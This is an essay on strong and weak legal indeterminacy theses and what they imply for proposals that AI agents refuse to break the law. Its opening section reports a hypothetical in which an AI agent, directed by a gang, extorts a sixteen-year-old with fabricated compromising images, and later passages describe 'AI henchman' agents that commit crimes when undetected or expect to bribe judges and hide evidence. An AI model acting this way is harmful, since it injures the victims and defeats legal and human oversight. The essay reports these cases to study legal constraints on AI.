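# Strong and weak legal indeterminacy theses and what they imply for constraining AI agents by law

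## Legal indeterminacy and the proposal that AI agents obey the law

Legal indeterminacy is the claim that statutes, court decisions and the other sources of law do not determine the outcomes of cases. In its strong form, the claim is that a judge can use the law to justify any result in any case. In weaker forms, the claim is that the law leaves only some cases unsettled, or that it has an answer but no one can reliably find it. Legal theorists have argued about this for roughly a century, nearly always with judges in mind. The debate now matters for AI too, because some legal scholars and AI researchers want AI agents (AI systems that plan and take actions by themselves in pursuit of a goal) to refuse to break the law. An agent can do that only if the law determines that some actions are illegal and the agent can find out which ones.

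Legal indeterminacy sometimes poses no problem for the proposal that AI agents obey the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical gang that tells an agent to watch a chat server for people who have just made money on cryptocurrency, and then to extort them. The agent picks a sixteen-year-old, fabricates compromising images of him, and threatens to send them to his family and classmates unless he hands over 90 percent of his holdings. This is extortion under US federal law, and competent lawyers would not disagree about it.

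Two US courts gave opposite answers on whether an AI agent violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US statute against unauthorized access to computers, when it shops for a user on a site that has barred it. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) uses the example of a user who types "buy me toilet paper on Amazon". Amazon has told Perplexity, the company behind the agent, that the agent may not enter the site. On March 9, 2026, a federal trial judge, Maxine Chesney, found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated the statute and barred its agents from Amazon's systems, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). On August 4, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit considered the same software and lifted the ban because the user "accessed" Amazon's computers and Perplexity did not, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’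 to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

### Three ways a case can stand to the law

Much of the vocabulary for sorting such cases comes from a single law review article, *On the Indeterminacy Crisis* (Solum, 1987). It starts from the legal materials, meaning all the authoritative sources (constitutions, statutes, regulations and decided cases). For any dispute, I is the set of all imaginable results, including every order a judge could issue, however ridiculous, and L is the set of results that a judge can reconcile with the legal materials. L is a subset of I, and the three categories describe how much of I it takes up.

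- A case is determinate when exactly one result fits the legal materials (L has one member).
- A case is underdetermined when more than one result fits them, but not every imaginable result (L has at least two members and is smaller than I).
- A case is indeterminate when every imaginable result fits them (L = I).

A toy lawsuit helps. A shop sues the company behind a shopping agent. Suppose the court must issue exactly one of five orders, and that nobody can imagine a sixth:

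1. The court dismisses the claim.
2. The company pays the shop damages.
3. The company keeps its agent off the shop's site.
4. The company pays damages to a stranger who has no part in the dispute.
5. The court declares that Mickey Mouse is the President of the United States.

The last two are adapted from Solum, who offers them as things no court could do even in the hardest case. What the law says about shopping agents then fixes the category:

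| Orders that fit the legal materials | Category | Who can win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Determinate | The company |
| 2, 3 | Underdetermined | The shop, by one remedy or the other |
| 1, 2, 3 | Underdetermined | Either side |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Indeterminate | Anyone at all |

If we set aside the odd possibility that no order fits, five orders give 31 possible versions of L. Five of these make the case determinate, one makes it indeterminate, and the other 25 make it underdetermined. The count does not measure how often real disputes fall into each category, but it does show how many possibilities lie between the law requiring one particular order and the law permitting all five. A good deal of the debate has gone wrong by overlooking these possibilities, since showing that a case is not determinate does not show that it is indeterminate.

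Solum defines an underdetermined case as one where L is a "nonidentical subset" of I, which means only that L leaves out part of I. Read literally, this definition also covers the determinate case in the first row of the table, where L leaves out four orders. Solum clearly intends three separate categories, and below, "underdetermined" always implies that at least two results fit.

The categories also depend on how finely one divides up the results, and this matters more for AI agents. Solum's later restatement, in the Legal Theory Lexicon's *Indeterminacy*, counts the reasoning of the court's opinion as part of the result. On that count hardly any case would be determinate, since two judges can nearly always reach the same order by somewhat different reasoning. Going the other way, one can boil a dispute down to a single question: was the action legal? Now there are only two imaginable results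 and the middle category disappears. Either one answer fits the law or both do, and both is all there are. So if each court in the Amazon case gave a defensible answer, the lawsuit was underdetermined, with Mickey Mouse safely excluded, while the yes-or-no question facing the agent was completely open. (Perhaps one court simply got it wrong. Disagreement alone cannot rule that out.)

The terms "easy" and "hard" do not correspond directly to these categories. In an easy case, at least one result is plainly wrong as a matter of law, and competent lawyers agree on the outcome. In a hard case, the law leaves open results that matter to the parties, often including who wins. Solum defines "hard" in two ways, which classify the case in the second row of the table differently. Under the first definition, a case is hard when the law allows either side to win, so this case is not hard, because the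 shop wins regardless. Under the second, a case is hard when the judge's choice substantially affects a significant practical interest of the parties, so this case is hard if the company could afford the damages but would not survive the ban.

The law may not settle every detail of an easy case. Solum's example is the routine traffic case, where the fine can vary within a range. Similarly, the gang in the extortion case would lose, but the law would still leave the judge some choice about the sentence.

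### From the formalists to critical legal studies

The debate began with the opposite extreme, legal formalism, which held that a judge could always deduce the outcome from existing law. John Zane wrote in 1918 that every judgment "consists of a pure deduction". Around 1930, legal realists such as Jerome Frank and Karl Llewellyn attacked this view because they doubted that rules explained what judges decided. They needed only one underdetermined case to refute formalism, since it was a claim about all cases.

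Critical legal studies, a loose movement of mostly left-wing scholars in American law schools, took up the realists' doubts in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1976 Duncan Kennedy argued that any system of rules and exceptions contains some indeterminacy, which few people would deny. By the mid-1980s Clare Dalton and others were writing that legal doctrine could not give determinate answers to particular disputes, and some in the movement held that a skilled lawyer could justify any result in any case. Indeterminacy mattered to these scholars politically because, if law does not decide cases, judges who present their decisions as legally required are hiding political choices. The scholars thought those choices mostly protected the powerful.

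Solum argues that the movement took the realists' counterexamples to formalism and treated them as the only kind of case there is. Legal education made this tempting. American law students learn from casebooks of appellate decisions, and editors often pick a decision because the law in it was unclear. Disputes with an obvious answer rarely reach a courtroom, so they are even less likely to appear in a casebook. This may well explain why the strong thesis appealed to law professors, but it does not show that the thesis is false. However, because the strong thesis is a claim about all cases, it is open to refutation by counterexample, the method the realists used against the formalists.

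### Agents that refuse illegal orders

The legal scholars O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, with their co-authors Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, ask what happens when capable agents take over work that people now do at a computer. Every agent has a principal, the person whose instructions it carries out. They use the term "law-following AI" for an agent that is loyal to its principal within the bounds of the law. It refuses illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones.

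They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which treats legal penalties as just another drawback to weigh. A henchman is careful, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop would endanger the cargo. Much of the time the two kinds of agent would behave identically. They would differ when a crime would be advantageous and unlikely to be detected, and the authors expect some customers to prefer the henchman for that reason.

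One alternative is to build agents that do what their users intend. This goal, known as intent-alignment, is the main focus of research on controlling AI systems. Proponents of requiring agents to obey the law support that research, but note that the problem remains unsolved, so even an honest user may end up with an agent that breaks the law. Solving it would still not help the sixteen-year-old, because an agent perfectly faithful to a gang of extortionists would commit extortion.

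Another option is for the developer to add moral constraints of its own choosing, but the authors worry about who gets to choose them. They cite the controversy over Google's Gemini in early 2024, when its image generator drew racially diverse German soldiers of 1943 and critics accused the company of building its employees' politics into the product. They argue that law has a more legitimate source, because in a republic elected legislatures enact it and independent courts interpret it.

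The proposal mainly concerns core criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful injury). It does not require perfect obedience to every law, and it allows that an agent might sometimes take an action that could turn out to be illegal. Its proponents think the case is strongest for agents that exercise government power, where immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits after the fact. The agent would read the law in ordinary language, as lawyers do, rather than rely on programmers to translate statutes into code.

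The idea has since grown into a broader programme. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, including O'Keefe, 2026) describes legal compliance as a "lower bound" on acceptable behaviour, to which developers can add other safeguards. One version would have an AI system follow the rules that would apply to a human in its position, whether or not those rules legally bind the system.

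### What the proposal needs from the law

The case for law over morality rests on law's legitimacy and on its being easier to work with. O'Keefe and colleagues say that people broadly agree on which sources count as law, whereas no such agreement exists for ethics. Legal rules tend to be clearer than moral maxims, and it is easier to tell a good legal argument from a bad one. When people disagree about what the law means, courts can settle the matter with authority, but ethics has no equivalent institution.

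All of this is plausible as a comparison between law and ethics. But being clearer than ethics is a fairly low bar, and an agent deciding whether to act needs to know what the law requires. The paper acknowledges "considerable disagreement about the content of law". Legitimacy also depends on clarity. If a statute fits both answers, the legislature has not chosen between them, so the agent's choice does not carry the legislature's authority.

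The appeal to courts is the best of these points, and the Amazon case shows both its strength and its limits. The courts did produce an answer, but the appeals court ruled five months after the trial judge, and an agent asked to buy toilet paper in April could not wait until August. The appeals court left its ruling in place on September 10 (*Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, MediaPost, 2026). However, it had decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win, and had sent the case back for further proceedings (*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman's blog, 2026). The ruling also raises a new question, posed by Techdirt, about which person does the accessing if the software does not.

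O'Keefe and colleagues list how an agent should decide whether an action is likely to be illegal as one of their open research questions. The agent could rely on its own reading of the law, but that reading might be wildly unorthodox, and many agents acting on such readings could destabilize the legal system. The agent might also conclude that the law is "genuinely indeterminate", which is a different problem from the answer being hard to find.

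The authors find it more appealing to have the agent predict how a court would rule. American federal judges already do something similar when they apply state law and have to guess how the state's highest court would rule. The prediction would need limits, because an agent that expects to bribe the judge or hide the evidence may correctly forecast a favorable verdict, but that doesn't make its action legal. A bigger problem is that many of the rules binding the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court, and government is where the authors most want law-following agents. Prediction is also weakest where there is little precedent. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the issue in the Amazon case as a "question of first impression", meaning one that no earlier decision had settled.

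Kolt and colleagues list several choices that designers still have to make before an AI agent can predict what the law requires, including which country's law it should follow and which method of interpretation it should use. These choices can affect the answer. An agent that follows the words of a statute and one that looks to its purpose may disagree about whether the same purchase is legal.

The same problem affects testing. O'Keefe and colleagues would let an agent operate in high-stakes settings only after it had reached a minimum score on an evaluation of how well it follows the law. Such an evaluation needs an answer key, which would be easy to write for extortion but not for the toilet paper case. An examiner who followed the latest ruling in that case would have marked one answer correct in April and the opposite answer correct in August.

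Proponents also want a way to tell an agent that is trying in good faith to follow a reasonable interpretation of the law from one that is merely rationalizing. This requires that some interpretations be unreasonable, as many interpretations of the law on extortion are. If the strong indeterminacy thesis were true, no interpretation would be unreasonable, and an AI henchman could give a respectable legal argument for every crime it committed.

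## The argument that legal doctrine can justify any result

A good litigator could write a respectable brief for either side of the Amazon case. Critical legal scholars saw this everyday skill as evidence that legal doctrine can support opposing results. Many of their arguments use only forms of reasoning that judges already accept, and do not depend on general scepticism about whether language can fix what a rule means.

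*Legal Indeterminacy* (Leiter, 1995) divides a legal justification into four parts: legitimate sources of law, legitimate ways of interpreting them, legitimate ways of classifying the facts, and the reasoning (such as deduction) that turns rules and facts into a decision. Hardly anyone in this debate objects to the deduction, and the critical scholars argued that the freedom to justify any result comes from the other parts.

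### Rules with a way out

Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, contrasts rules with standards. A rule tells an official to respond to easily identified facts, as when people gain the legal capacity to make contracts at twenty-one. A standard, such as good faith or reasonableness, names the goal directly and leaves the official to work out what serves it. Rules bring certainty but also errors. An age limit of twenty-one excludes some mature twenty-year-olds and admits some immature adults. Lawmakers who choose the rule prefer those errors to letting officials judge each person's maturity.

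According to Kennedy, much of contract law looks like rules but works like standards. In one of two examples that Solum quotes, an employer promises more money for the same work midway through a contract. The promise does not bind, because the employee gives nothing new in return (it lacks "consideration"). But it may bind if the judge finds that the parties implicitly cancelled the old contract and made a new one at the higher price. This counter-rule covers almost exactly the same situations as the rule.

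American courts reached opposite results in two well-known cases where an employer promised more pay for work already under contract. In *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico* (1902), fishermen who had sailed to Alaska for the salmon season stopped work until their employer's agent promised them roughly double pay, and the court refused to enforce the promise. In *Schwartzreich v. Bauman-Basch* (1921), a coat designer with a better offer elsewhere got a raise from $90 to $100 a week, and the court enforced it on the ground that the designer and employer had cancelled the first contract.

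Kennedy, who credits the legal realists with the insight, argues that a skilled judge choosing between the rule and the counter-rule is really deciding whether anyone was coerced. That fits these two cases rather well. The fishermen could coerce their employer because it had no replacements within reach, whereas the designer merely had another job offer. If so, the law is more predictable than it looks, since a lawyer who knew that coercion was the real question could have made a decent guess at both results.

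The second example is the law of mistake. A court will undo a contract if both parties were mistaken about the "substance" of what they were trading, but not if they were mistaken about a "mere quality". In *Sherwood v. Walker* (1887), Michigan's highest court let a seller back out of selling a cow that both sides had believed was barren but turned out to be pregnant. In *Wood v. Boynton* (1885), Wisconsin's highest court refused to undo the sale, for one dollar, of a small stone that turned out to be a diamond worth about $700. It is hard to see why fertility is part of a cow's substance if being a diamond is not part of a stone's. Kennedy concludes that judges in such cases are weighing what would be fair without saying so, and that they might create less uncertainty if they admitted it.

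This example is stronger than the one about changing a contract, because no unstated question obviously explains why the results differ. Still, it shows only that the words "substance" and "quality" do little to settle a dispute about a real mistake. If both parties had known that the cow was pregnant, the seller would have had no case under either word.

### Restating precedents and facts

An advocate can also change what a precedent stands for. In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed a Scottish woman to sue the maker of a ginger beer that she said contained a decomposed snail. An advocate can state the decision narrowly, as a rule about foreign bodies in opaque drink bottles, or broadly, as a rule about any manufacturer whose carelessness injures a consumer. Someone burned by a faulty kettle wins under this precedent only if it is stated broadly.

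Yablon (1985) argues in *The Indeterminacy of the Law* that a practised advocate can always find a legal justification for the result he wants. He can adjust how specifically he states the authorities and how he describes the facts until he has something to call "controlling" and a way to distinguish whatever his opponent cites. Yablon's example is the parol evidence rule, which stops people from using earlier or side promises to contradict a final written contract. A judge can cite the rule to dismiss a claim, or let the same claim go ahead by saying that the document was not the parties' complete agreement or that its terms are ambiguous. Policy arguments do not settle the question, because each side has one. Enforcing the document encourages careful drafting, while looking behind it protects people from the consequences of their lawyers' bad drafting.

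Unlike most defenders of the thesis, Yablon takes prediction seriously. Lawyers tell clients every day whether they have a case, and they are often right. He thinks a case can be arguable both ways and still be entirely predictable. The usual compromise, that easy cases are predictable and hard ones are not, misses this. To forecast a federal trial judge's ruling, he would first read that judge's recent decisions, then those of the appeals court likely to review the case, then those of the judge's colleagues. He places the Supreme Court "perhaps fourth", although it stands at the top of the official hierarchy.

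So Yablon does not claim that anything can happen in court. He claims that doctrine never adequately explains what does happen, much as oxygen never adequately explains a fire, although no fire burns without it. (Joseph Singer, another critical scholar, looked to the social context of decisions for the missing explanation.)

His evidence is that opposing lawyers always manage to fill their briefs. But he also says that lawyers can easily construct arguments that make perfect sense within existing doctrine and that no real judge would adopt. Much of the dispute over the strong thesis is about whether such arguments count as reconciling a result with the law. If they do, the thesis becomes much easier to defend but also much less alarming, because nobody can win with them. If they do not, two full briefs prove very little.

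Mark Kelman made the parallel argument about facts in a 1981 article on criminal law. He worked through the cases that American law students usually read, argued each one both ways, and found the same few moves recurring. The best known is the choice of time frame. In 1944 an Alabama court threw out a man's conviction for public drunkenness because police had arrested him, drunk, at his home and taken him out onto a highway, so he had not gone there voluntarily. In 1956 New York's highest court allowed a charge against an epileptic driver who had a seizure at the wheel and killed four children. He was not acting voluntarily at that moment either, but the court allowed the charge because he had chosen to drive knowing he was prone to seizures.

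If we start the Alabama story earlier, we find a man who chose to get drunk and who may have done something to bring the police to his door. If we start the New York story at the seizure, nobody is to blame. Judges can also affect blame by describing a long evening as one event or as several. Kelman thought that courts make such choices without noticing them and then present the outcome as though the law had required it. He believed that close inspection would reveal such choices even in cases that seem easy.

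The two cases do not quite show that. A driver who knows he has seizures can foresee a crash far more easily than a man drinking at home can foresee that the police will carry him to a highway. A court could defend the different results on the ground of foreseeability, which is an ordinary legal idea. Kelman is right that neither court had to justify where it began its account of the events, but those choices may still be justifiable.

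### Conflicting ideals within one doctrine

Clare Dalton and Jay Feinman looked for a deeper source of indeterminacy. In *An Essay in the Deconstruction of Contract Doctrine* (1985), Dalton argues that three oppositions run through contract law: private and public, subjective and objective, form and substance. Judges and commentators favour one side of each pair and then fall back on the other. For example, courts usually explain that they set aside a contract made under duress because the victim did not truly consent. But judges cannot observe the victim's state of mind, so they infer the lack of consent from how unequal the exchange was. The doctrine of duress, which was supposed to be about private will, therefore depends on a public standard of fairness.

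Dalton applies this to unmarried couples who separate. In one case she mentions, a court gave nothing to a woman who had lived with a man for twenty years, raised his children and helped him set up in business. A judge deciding such a claim has to say whether the couple had an implied agreement and whether the woman gave something in exchange for it. The judge can describe her work as one half of a bargain, or as what people do for each other out of affection. Dalton thinks ideas about women and relationships determine which description the judge picks. In a line Solum quotes, she says that "opposing arguments can be made with equal force".

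Feinman traced the instability to two views of human life. According to a passage in Solum, he held that contract law treats people both as isolated individuals and as members of communities, and that it relies on the state to protect a freedom that the state also threatens. Promissory estoppel, which Feinman studied, illustrates the conflict between the two views. It lets courts enforce a promise that was not part of a bargain if someone reasonably relied on it. Suppose an uncle promises his niece $10,000 towards a car, she buys the car, and he changes his mind. Treating them as isolated individuals suggests that he is free to do so, since he got nothing in return, while treating them as members of a community suggests that he should answer for the position he put her in.

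The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied that critical scholars had confused competition between principles with contradiction. Two principles can favor different outcomes, and the law can still strike a workable compromise between them. For example, the rule might be that the uncle owes nothing unless his niece's reliance was foreseeable and reasonable. That would settle many disputes over family promises, though not all.

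Solum adds that a dispute about what justifies a rule need not make its application uncertain. People can disagree about why the age of majority is twenty-one without doubting that a twelve-year-old is a minor. But he grants that judges often consult a rule's purpose to decide how it applies, and that disagreement about the purpose then leads to disagreement about the result.

Dalton closely analyzes comparatively few texts, and many of her older cases come from a casebook that she praises for "its methodical collection of contradictory decisions". She tries to show that the pattern is general by drawing on cases from different periods and on the *Restatement*, an influential summary of American contract law. This makes a reasonable case that the same conflicts keep coming back, but it does not show that they leave every contract dispute open, since cases collected for their contradictions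 may not be typical.

### What the critical scholars wanted

Scholars in critical legal studies (CLS) disagreed about what their examples proved. In *What CLS Meant by the Indeterminacy Thesis*, Akbar Rasulov, a professor of international law at Glasgow, finds two formulations of the thesis in their work. One, which he calls conceptualist, treats indeterminacy as an objective feature of the legal system. On this view, concepts such as property, consent and duress allow so many valid interpretations that a rule built on them cannot settle much by itself. Whoever applies the rule has to bring in something from outside, which may be a prejudice or a political agenda.

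In the other formulation, which is phenomenological, indeterminacy is an experience a person has when reading the law. A layperson may find a statute clear while a trained lawyer finds it ambiguous. An activist may notice a possibility in an old doctrine that an academic with no stake in the matter overlooks. Rasulov associates this version with Duncan Kennedy and Peter Gabel.

He then tries to combine the two. Groups of lawyers, such as the defence bar or abortion-rights advocates, spend years writing briefs, judgments and articles to make a rule look more open or more settled. How open it looks at any time depends on how hard and how long people have fought over it. People fight harder where more is at stake, so some rules are easier to open up than others. According to Rasulov, no single judge or scholar can make a large change of this kind, and nobody can do it overnight.

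Rasulov's version is attractive as history, but it is much weaker than the claim that any judge can justify any result in any case. If a movement needs years to unsettle a rule, the rule constrains people in the meantime. His version does keep what reformers most wanted, and he offers it to progressive lawyers as a source of empowerment, since people can unsettle law that others have made to look settled.

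Solum also saw why the strong thesis appealed to critical scholars. It let those who thought the law unjust look for radical results in existing doctrine, whereas they would have had little to do inside a law school if they also thought the law rigid. But he argued that the thesis defeats the movement's own purposes. Critical scholars also held that legal categories entrench the powerful by making social arrangements look natural. James Boyle, himself a critical scholar, asked how doctrine could be indeterminate if its metaphors really constrained people's thinking. Under the strong thesis, a judge could reach a just result however bad the doctrine was, so bad doctrine would hardly matter.

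Solum also worried that the strong thesis might liberate government officials, since those who became convinced that law never constrains them would conclude that it is no barrier to repression. Singer had already replied to this kind of worry that people do not want "just to be beastly to each other", and that not all government officials admire Hitler and Stalin. Solum called this view "profoundly optimistic". Their disagreement is about the effects of believing the strong thesis and doesn't bear on whether it is true.

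### One easy case is enough

The most direct reply to the strong thesis needs a single example. Kenney Hegland and Frederick Schauer each published a version in 1985, and Solum's followed two years later. The Legal Theory Lexicon, which credits Schauer with the name "the argument from easy cases", tells of a man called Ben who spent the afternoon of February 14, 2004 on a beach in California. He looked at the ocean, read a book and talked politics with friends while one of them grilled chicken. He discussed no business. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust statute, makes it a felony to monopolize trade among the states. The argument then goes like this:

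1. According to the strong thesis, every imaginable result in every case fits the legal materials.
2. Convicting Ben under section 2 for his afternoon at the beach is an imaginable result.
3. No legally valid argument supports that conviction.
4. So at least one imaginable result does not fit the legal materials, and the strong thesis is false.

The argument depends on its third step. A court might still convict Ben if witnesses lied or the judge was deranged. But the conviction would be legally wrong, while the strong thesis implies that it would be legally right. Hegland asked for "just one case in which doctrine determines outcomes", but the argument needs only a case in which the law excludes one result, even if it leaves several others open.

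A defender of the claim that doctrine can justify any result could dispute what counts as a case. Solum admits that his argument against the claim is simplest when a case means a claim that some conduct violates a particular rule. If a case means any dispute between people, the argument is slightly harder to make. Walking a dog does not violate the antitrust laws, but it might violate a rule about jaywalking or dog waste. He therefore gives the example of a homeowner eating ice cream in her own home, who has broken no rule at all. Someone could object that this is not a case either, since nobody would sue. Solum replies that nobody would sue because the law so clearly gives them no grounds to do so.

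A defender of the strong thesis might instead point out that Ben could have committed a felony just by talking with his friends. Suppose that he and his friends run rival companies and plot to monopolize a market while eating the chicken. There would then be a legal basis for convicting him. But the strong thesis implies that the conviction fits the law on the original facts, and the defender has shown only that it fits the law on the new ones. By adding facts, the defender has conceded that the original facts were not enough, which is the claim made in the third step. The example also shows how the law constrains outcomes, since the verdict now depends on whether the plot took place.

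Kelman's technique is harder to dismiss this way because it adds no new facts. The Alabama man's drinking was already part of his story, and the question was whether to count it. But widening the time frame only helps if the wider frame contains something relevant. If Ben has never had anything to do with a business, a prosecutor couldn't show a monopoly even by starting the story at his birth.

Restating a precedent more broadly or narrowly also cannot justify every result. An advocate can read Donoghue v Stevenson, in which a woman found a snail in her ginger beer, as covering kettles, cars or only ginger beer, but no reading requires her to compensate the manufacturer.

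### How old is thirty-five?

In *Deconstructing the Legislative Veto*, Girardeau Spann (1984) argued that it is impossible to tell whether *INS v. Chadha* was decided rightly or wrongly. In that 1983 case, the US Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel executive decisions without passing a new law. Solum reports that Spann also said that what made doctrine indeterminate in *Chadha* would make it indeterminate in all other cases, including those under the constitutional rule that a president must be at least thirty-five. That rule is a tougher test for his side because it looks about as clear as a rule can be.

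The argument is that a rule should be read in light of the principle behind it. The principle behind the minimum age for presidents may be that only mature people should hold the office, so a court could allow a precocious thirty-four-year-old to become president.

The second step has some historical support. Heritage Foundation's *The Presidential Eligibility Clause* cites Joseph Story, an early Supreme Court justice, who connected the age requirement with the "character and talents" of a man in middle age. But the Constitution also sets minimum ages of twenty-five for representatives and thirty for senators. Drafters who wanted someone to assess each candidate's maturity had no need to set three different ages. On Kennedy's own account of rules, lawmakers choose numbers because they do not trust officials to apply the purpose directly, and they accept that the limit will exclude some suitable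 people. A court that reads the purpose back into the number restores the discretion that the drafters chose the number to prevent.

Solum grants Spann's premises for the sake of argument. A precocious thirty-four-year-old might then be eligible, but a very immature eleven-year-old still would not be. The strong thesis claims that the law permits every imaginable result. Spann's reading only loosens the limit, so the law may leave some candidacies open but still rules out others.

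A reading that adjusts the Constitution's minimum age of thirty-five for presidents to modern conditions can raise the limit as well as lower it. *The Metaphysics of American Law*, a 1985 article by Gary Peller, suggested that the limit might now be lower because mass media make children worldly sooner. The blog post *Is Obama Too Young to Be President?* (2008) discusses an argument by the law professor Steven Calabresi that, on a dynamic reading of the Constitution, Barack Obama, who had just turned forty-seven, was too young for the office. If lawyers accepted both arguments as reasonable, people on either side of thirty-five could no longer be sure whether they were eligible, although eleven-year-olds would still clearly be excluded. The post adds that most serious defenders of dynamic interpretation do not apply it to numerical limits.

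Mark Tushnet, another critical scholar, came close to an argument for letting the eleven-year-old take office. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Extra Credit* (2013), he imagines a sixteen-year-old guru whose supporters sincerely believe in reincarnation. They count his age from an earlier life and argue that the government would be establishing a religion if it rejected their definition of age. The argument does not depend on maturity, so it would work equally well for an eleven-year-old guru, and Solum's answer to Spann does not address it.

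Tushnet's example of an arguably eligible eleven-year-old depends on a religion with a guru, sincere believers and past lives. An ordinary eleven-year-old is still ineligible. The Laboratorium's *Rules Are Relative* (2012) makes a similar argument using physics. It imagines a fifteen-year-old who travels into space at about 87 percent of the speed of light and returns thirty-five years after her birth, having lived through only twenty-five. Whether she meets the Senate's minimum age of thirty is, as the post says, a good question. The post concludes that any text becomes ambiguous under a hard enough hypothetical. That may be true, but an age requirement works very well if it is unclear only for candidates who have travelled near the speed of light.

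Apart from the added facts, the main flaw in the argument made by the guru's supporters is that hardly any lawyer would accept it. Solum openly relies on this standard, holding that a result fits the law only if the legal profession would regard the argument for it as acceptable. Critical scholars can reply that professional opinion changes, and that people work to change it. Leiter answers that this is irrelevant to anyone worried about courts today. A case that is easy now may be hard in fifty years, but those who call it easy do not claim that it will stay that way.

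### Is the refutation worth anything?

Leiter agrees that the strong thesis is implausible, but complains that it was too easy to refute. He writes that Solum "makes far too much out of this distinction" between indeterminate and underdetermined cases, and so misses the point of most indeterminacy arguments. People who doubt the legitimacy of courts need to show only that more than one result is justifiable, not that every imaginable result is. A judge with two justifiable results is not free to choose a third, but nothing in the law controls her choice between the two.

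If the law lets either side win the toy lawsuit over the shopping agent, it does not help the loser that the court had no power to award the money to a stranger. Leiter adds that Solum accepts that the law underdetermines results "in many, but not all, actual cases", which Leiter thinks is enough for the critics' argument.

Leiter claims too much on that last point. Solum's concession covers even the routine traffic case, and nobody has doubted the rule of law because a fine may lawfully be either $80 or $100. The argument should have been mainly about hard cases, which should trouble us because the choices the law leaves open there matter to the parties. Solum's distinction between underdetermined and indeterminate cases doesn't separate these serious choices from trivial ones, and neither does Leiter's test of whether the law allows more than one outcome.

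Leiter's point about the examples is stronger. An afternoon at the beach is as unrepresentative as the disputes in a casebook, because people choose such examples for being impossible to litigate. Ben did not monopolize anything, but we learn almost nothing from that about whether antitrust law is clear when two large companies want to merge.

Examples close to a real controversy are better, and Solum gives one. In *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971), the Supreme Court set out a three-part test for deciding whether a law unconstitutionally supports religion. Many lawyers thought the test hopelessly vague, but Solum wrote that any court applying it would certainly strike down a law that used state money to raise the pay of teachers in religious schools, since those were the facts of *Lemon* itself.

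In 2022, after decades of criticism, the Supreme Court declared that it had abandoned the *Lemon* test. Solum's sentence is still true of courts that apply the test, but courts no longer do. The question was hard enough to reach the Supreme Court in 1971, became easy because the Court answered it, and lost that answer when the Court changed its mind. Rasulov describes roughly this process. The example also supports Leiter's remark about time, since a school board in 1987 could rely on *Lemon* regardless of what the Court would do in 2022.

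The critical scholars' own doctrines supply more examples. If the coat designer had asked for $100 a week and his employer had refused, he would get $90 under both the rule and the counter-rule, because there would be no new agreement for a court to find. This example is much harder to dismiss than Ben's afternoon, since it involves the same doctrine, the same parties and a claim that someone might bring. It shows that a rule and a counter-rule can leave one question open while settling a closely related one.

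## Arguments from the nature of language and from hidden causes of decisions

The argument from easy cases assumes that words have settled applications. If Ben spends an afternoon at the beach reading a book and eating chicken, convicting him of monopolizing trade is legally wrong only if "monopolize" does not cover what he did. Some defenders of the strong thesis attacked that assumption, arguing that no rule in any language settles how people should apply it. Others accepted that lawyers can predict the outcomes of easy cases, but argued that something other than law explains why they can.

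### Rules that fit any action

Felix Cohen, a legal realist, wrote in 1931 that past decisions always fit several rules, and that these rules conflict about how to decide the current case. Half a century later, Mark Tushnet supported a similar claim with a puzzle commonly attributed to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. The puzzle is that any rule can be interpreted so that a given action follows it, and also so that the same action breaks it.

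Solum illustrates the puzzle with a traffic code that requires drivers of motor vehicles to stop at red lights. A man drives a blue Mercedes through a red light on a Tuesday. It is logically possible that "motor vehicle" has never applied to blue Mercedes on Tuesdays. The legislature could define a motor vehicle as any wheeled, self-propelled device for transportation, but the sceptic could then say that the round things on a blue Mercedes do not count as wheels on Tuesdays. Any definition of "wheel" would use more words, which the sceptic could also reinterpret.

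Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein makes the same point about arithmetic. Suppose you have never added 68 and 57 before, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another function, "quus". In a simplified form:

- x quus y = 5, if x is 68 and y is 57
- x quus y = x + y, for all other numbers

Every sum you have done fits both functions, so your past answers do not show which one you were following. Saying that you learned to add by counting does not settle the question, because the sceptic can then ask what you meant by "count". If even addition is open to this doubt, statutes are open to it too.

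### What shared practice settles

Frank Michelman replied that Tushnet had taken only half of Wittgenstein's lesson. Nothing on a signpost determines whether to follow its pointed or blunt end, but a traveller who follows the blunt end has still misread it, because people share a practice of reading signposts. Kripke's own answer also appeals to a community. We count someone as having mastered a rule if their answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct them when they don't. Drivers, police officers and judges all agree that the Mercedes had to stop, and on this view their agreement is enough to make the driver wrong.

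The sceptic can object that the rule of law then rests on the brute fact that people agree. Solum asks what else it could rest on. We can sensibly ask whether traffic lights should use red or blue, or whether to have traffic laws at all. But once we have adopted the rule about red lights, he sees no point in asking for a further justification for our agreement about what it means, since it is unclear what we would do if the answer were unsatisfactory.

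His main reply distinguishes logical possibility from practical possibility. It is logically possible that you are a brain in a vat and a scientist is feeding you the experience of reading this sentence, but this does not affect what you do next. Likewise, nobody drives differently because blue Mercedes might not be vehicles on Tuesdays. But people do have to plan for hard cases. For example, a company that might lose a lawsuit over its shopping agent has a reason to change the agent now.

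This leaves Wittgenstein's puzzle unsolved, but the puzzle is of little use to critics of the courts, because a doubt that applies equally to traffic codes, sums and shopping lists gives us no special reason to distrust judges. The puzzle also undermines the strong thesis that every result fits the law. Wittgenstein went on to say that if every action can be made to accord with a rule, every action can also be made to conflict with it, so there is neither accord nor conflict. If the sceptic is right, it makes no sense to say that any result fits the law, and even a skilled lawyer cannot justify one.

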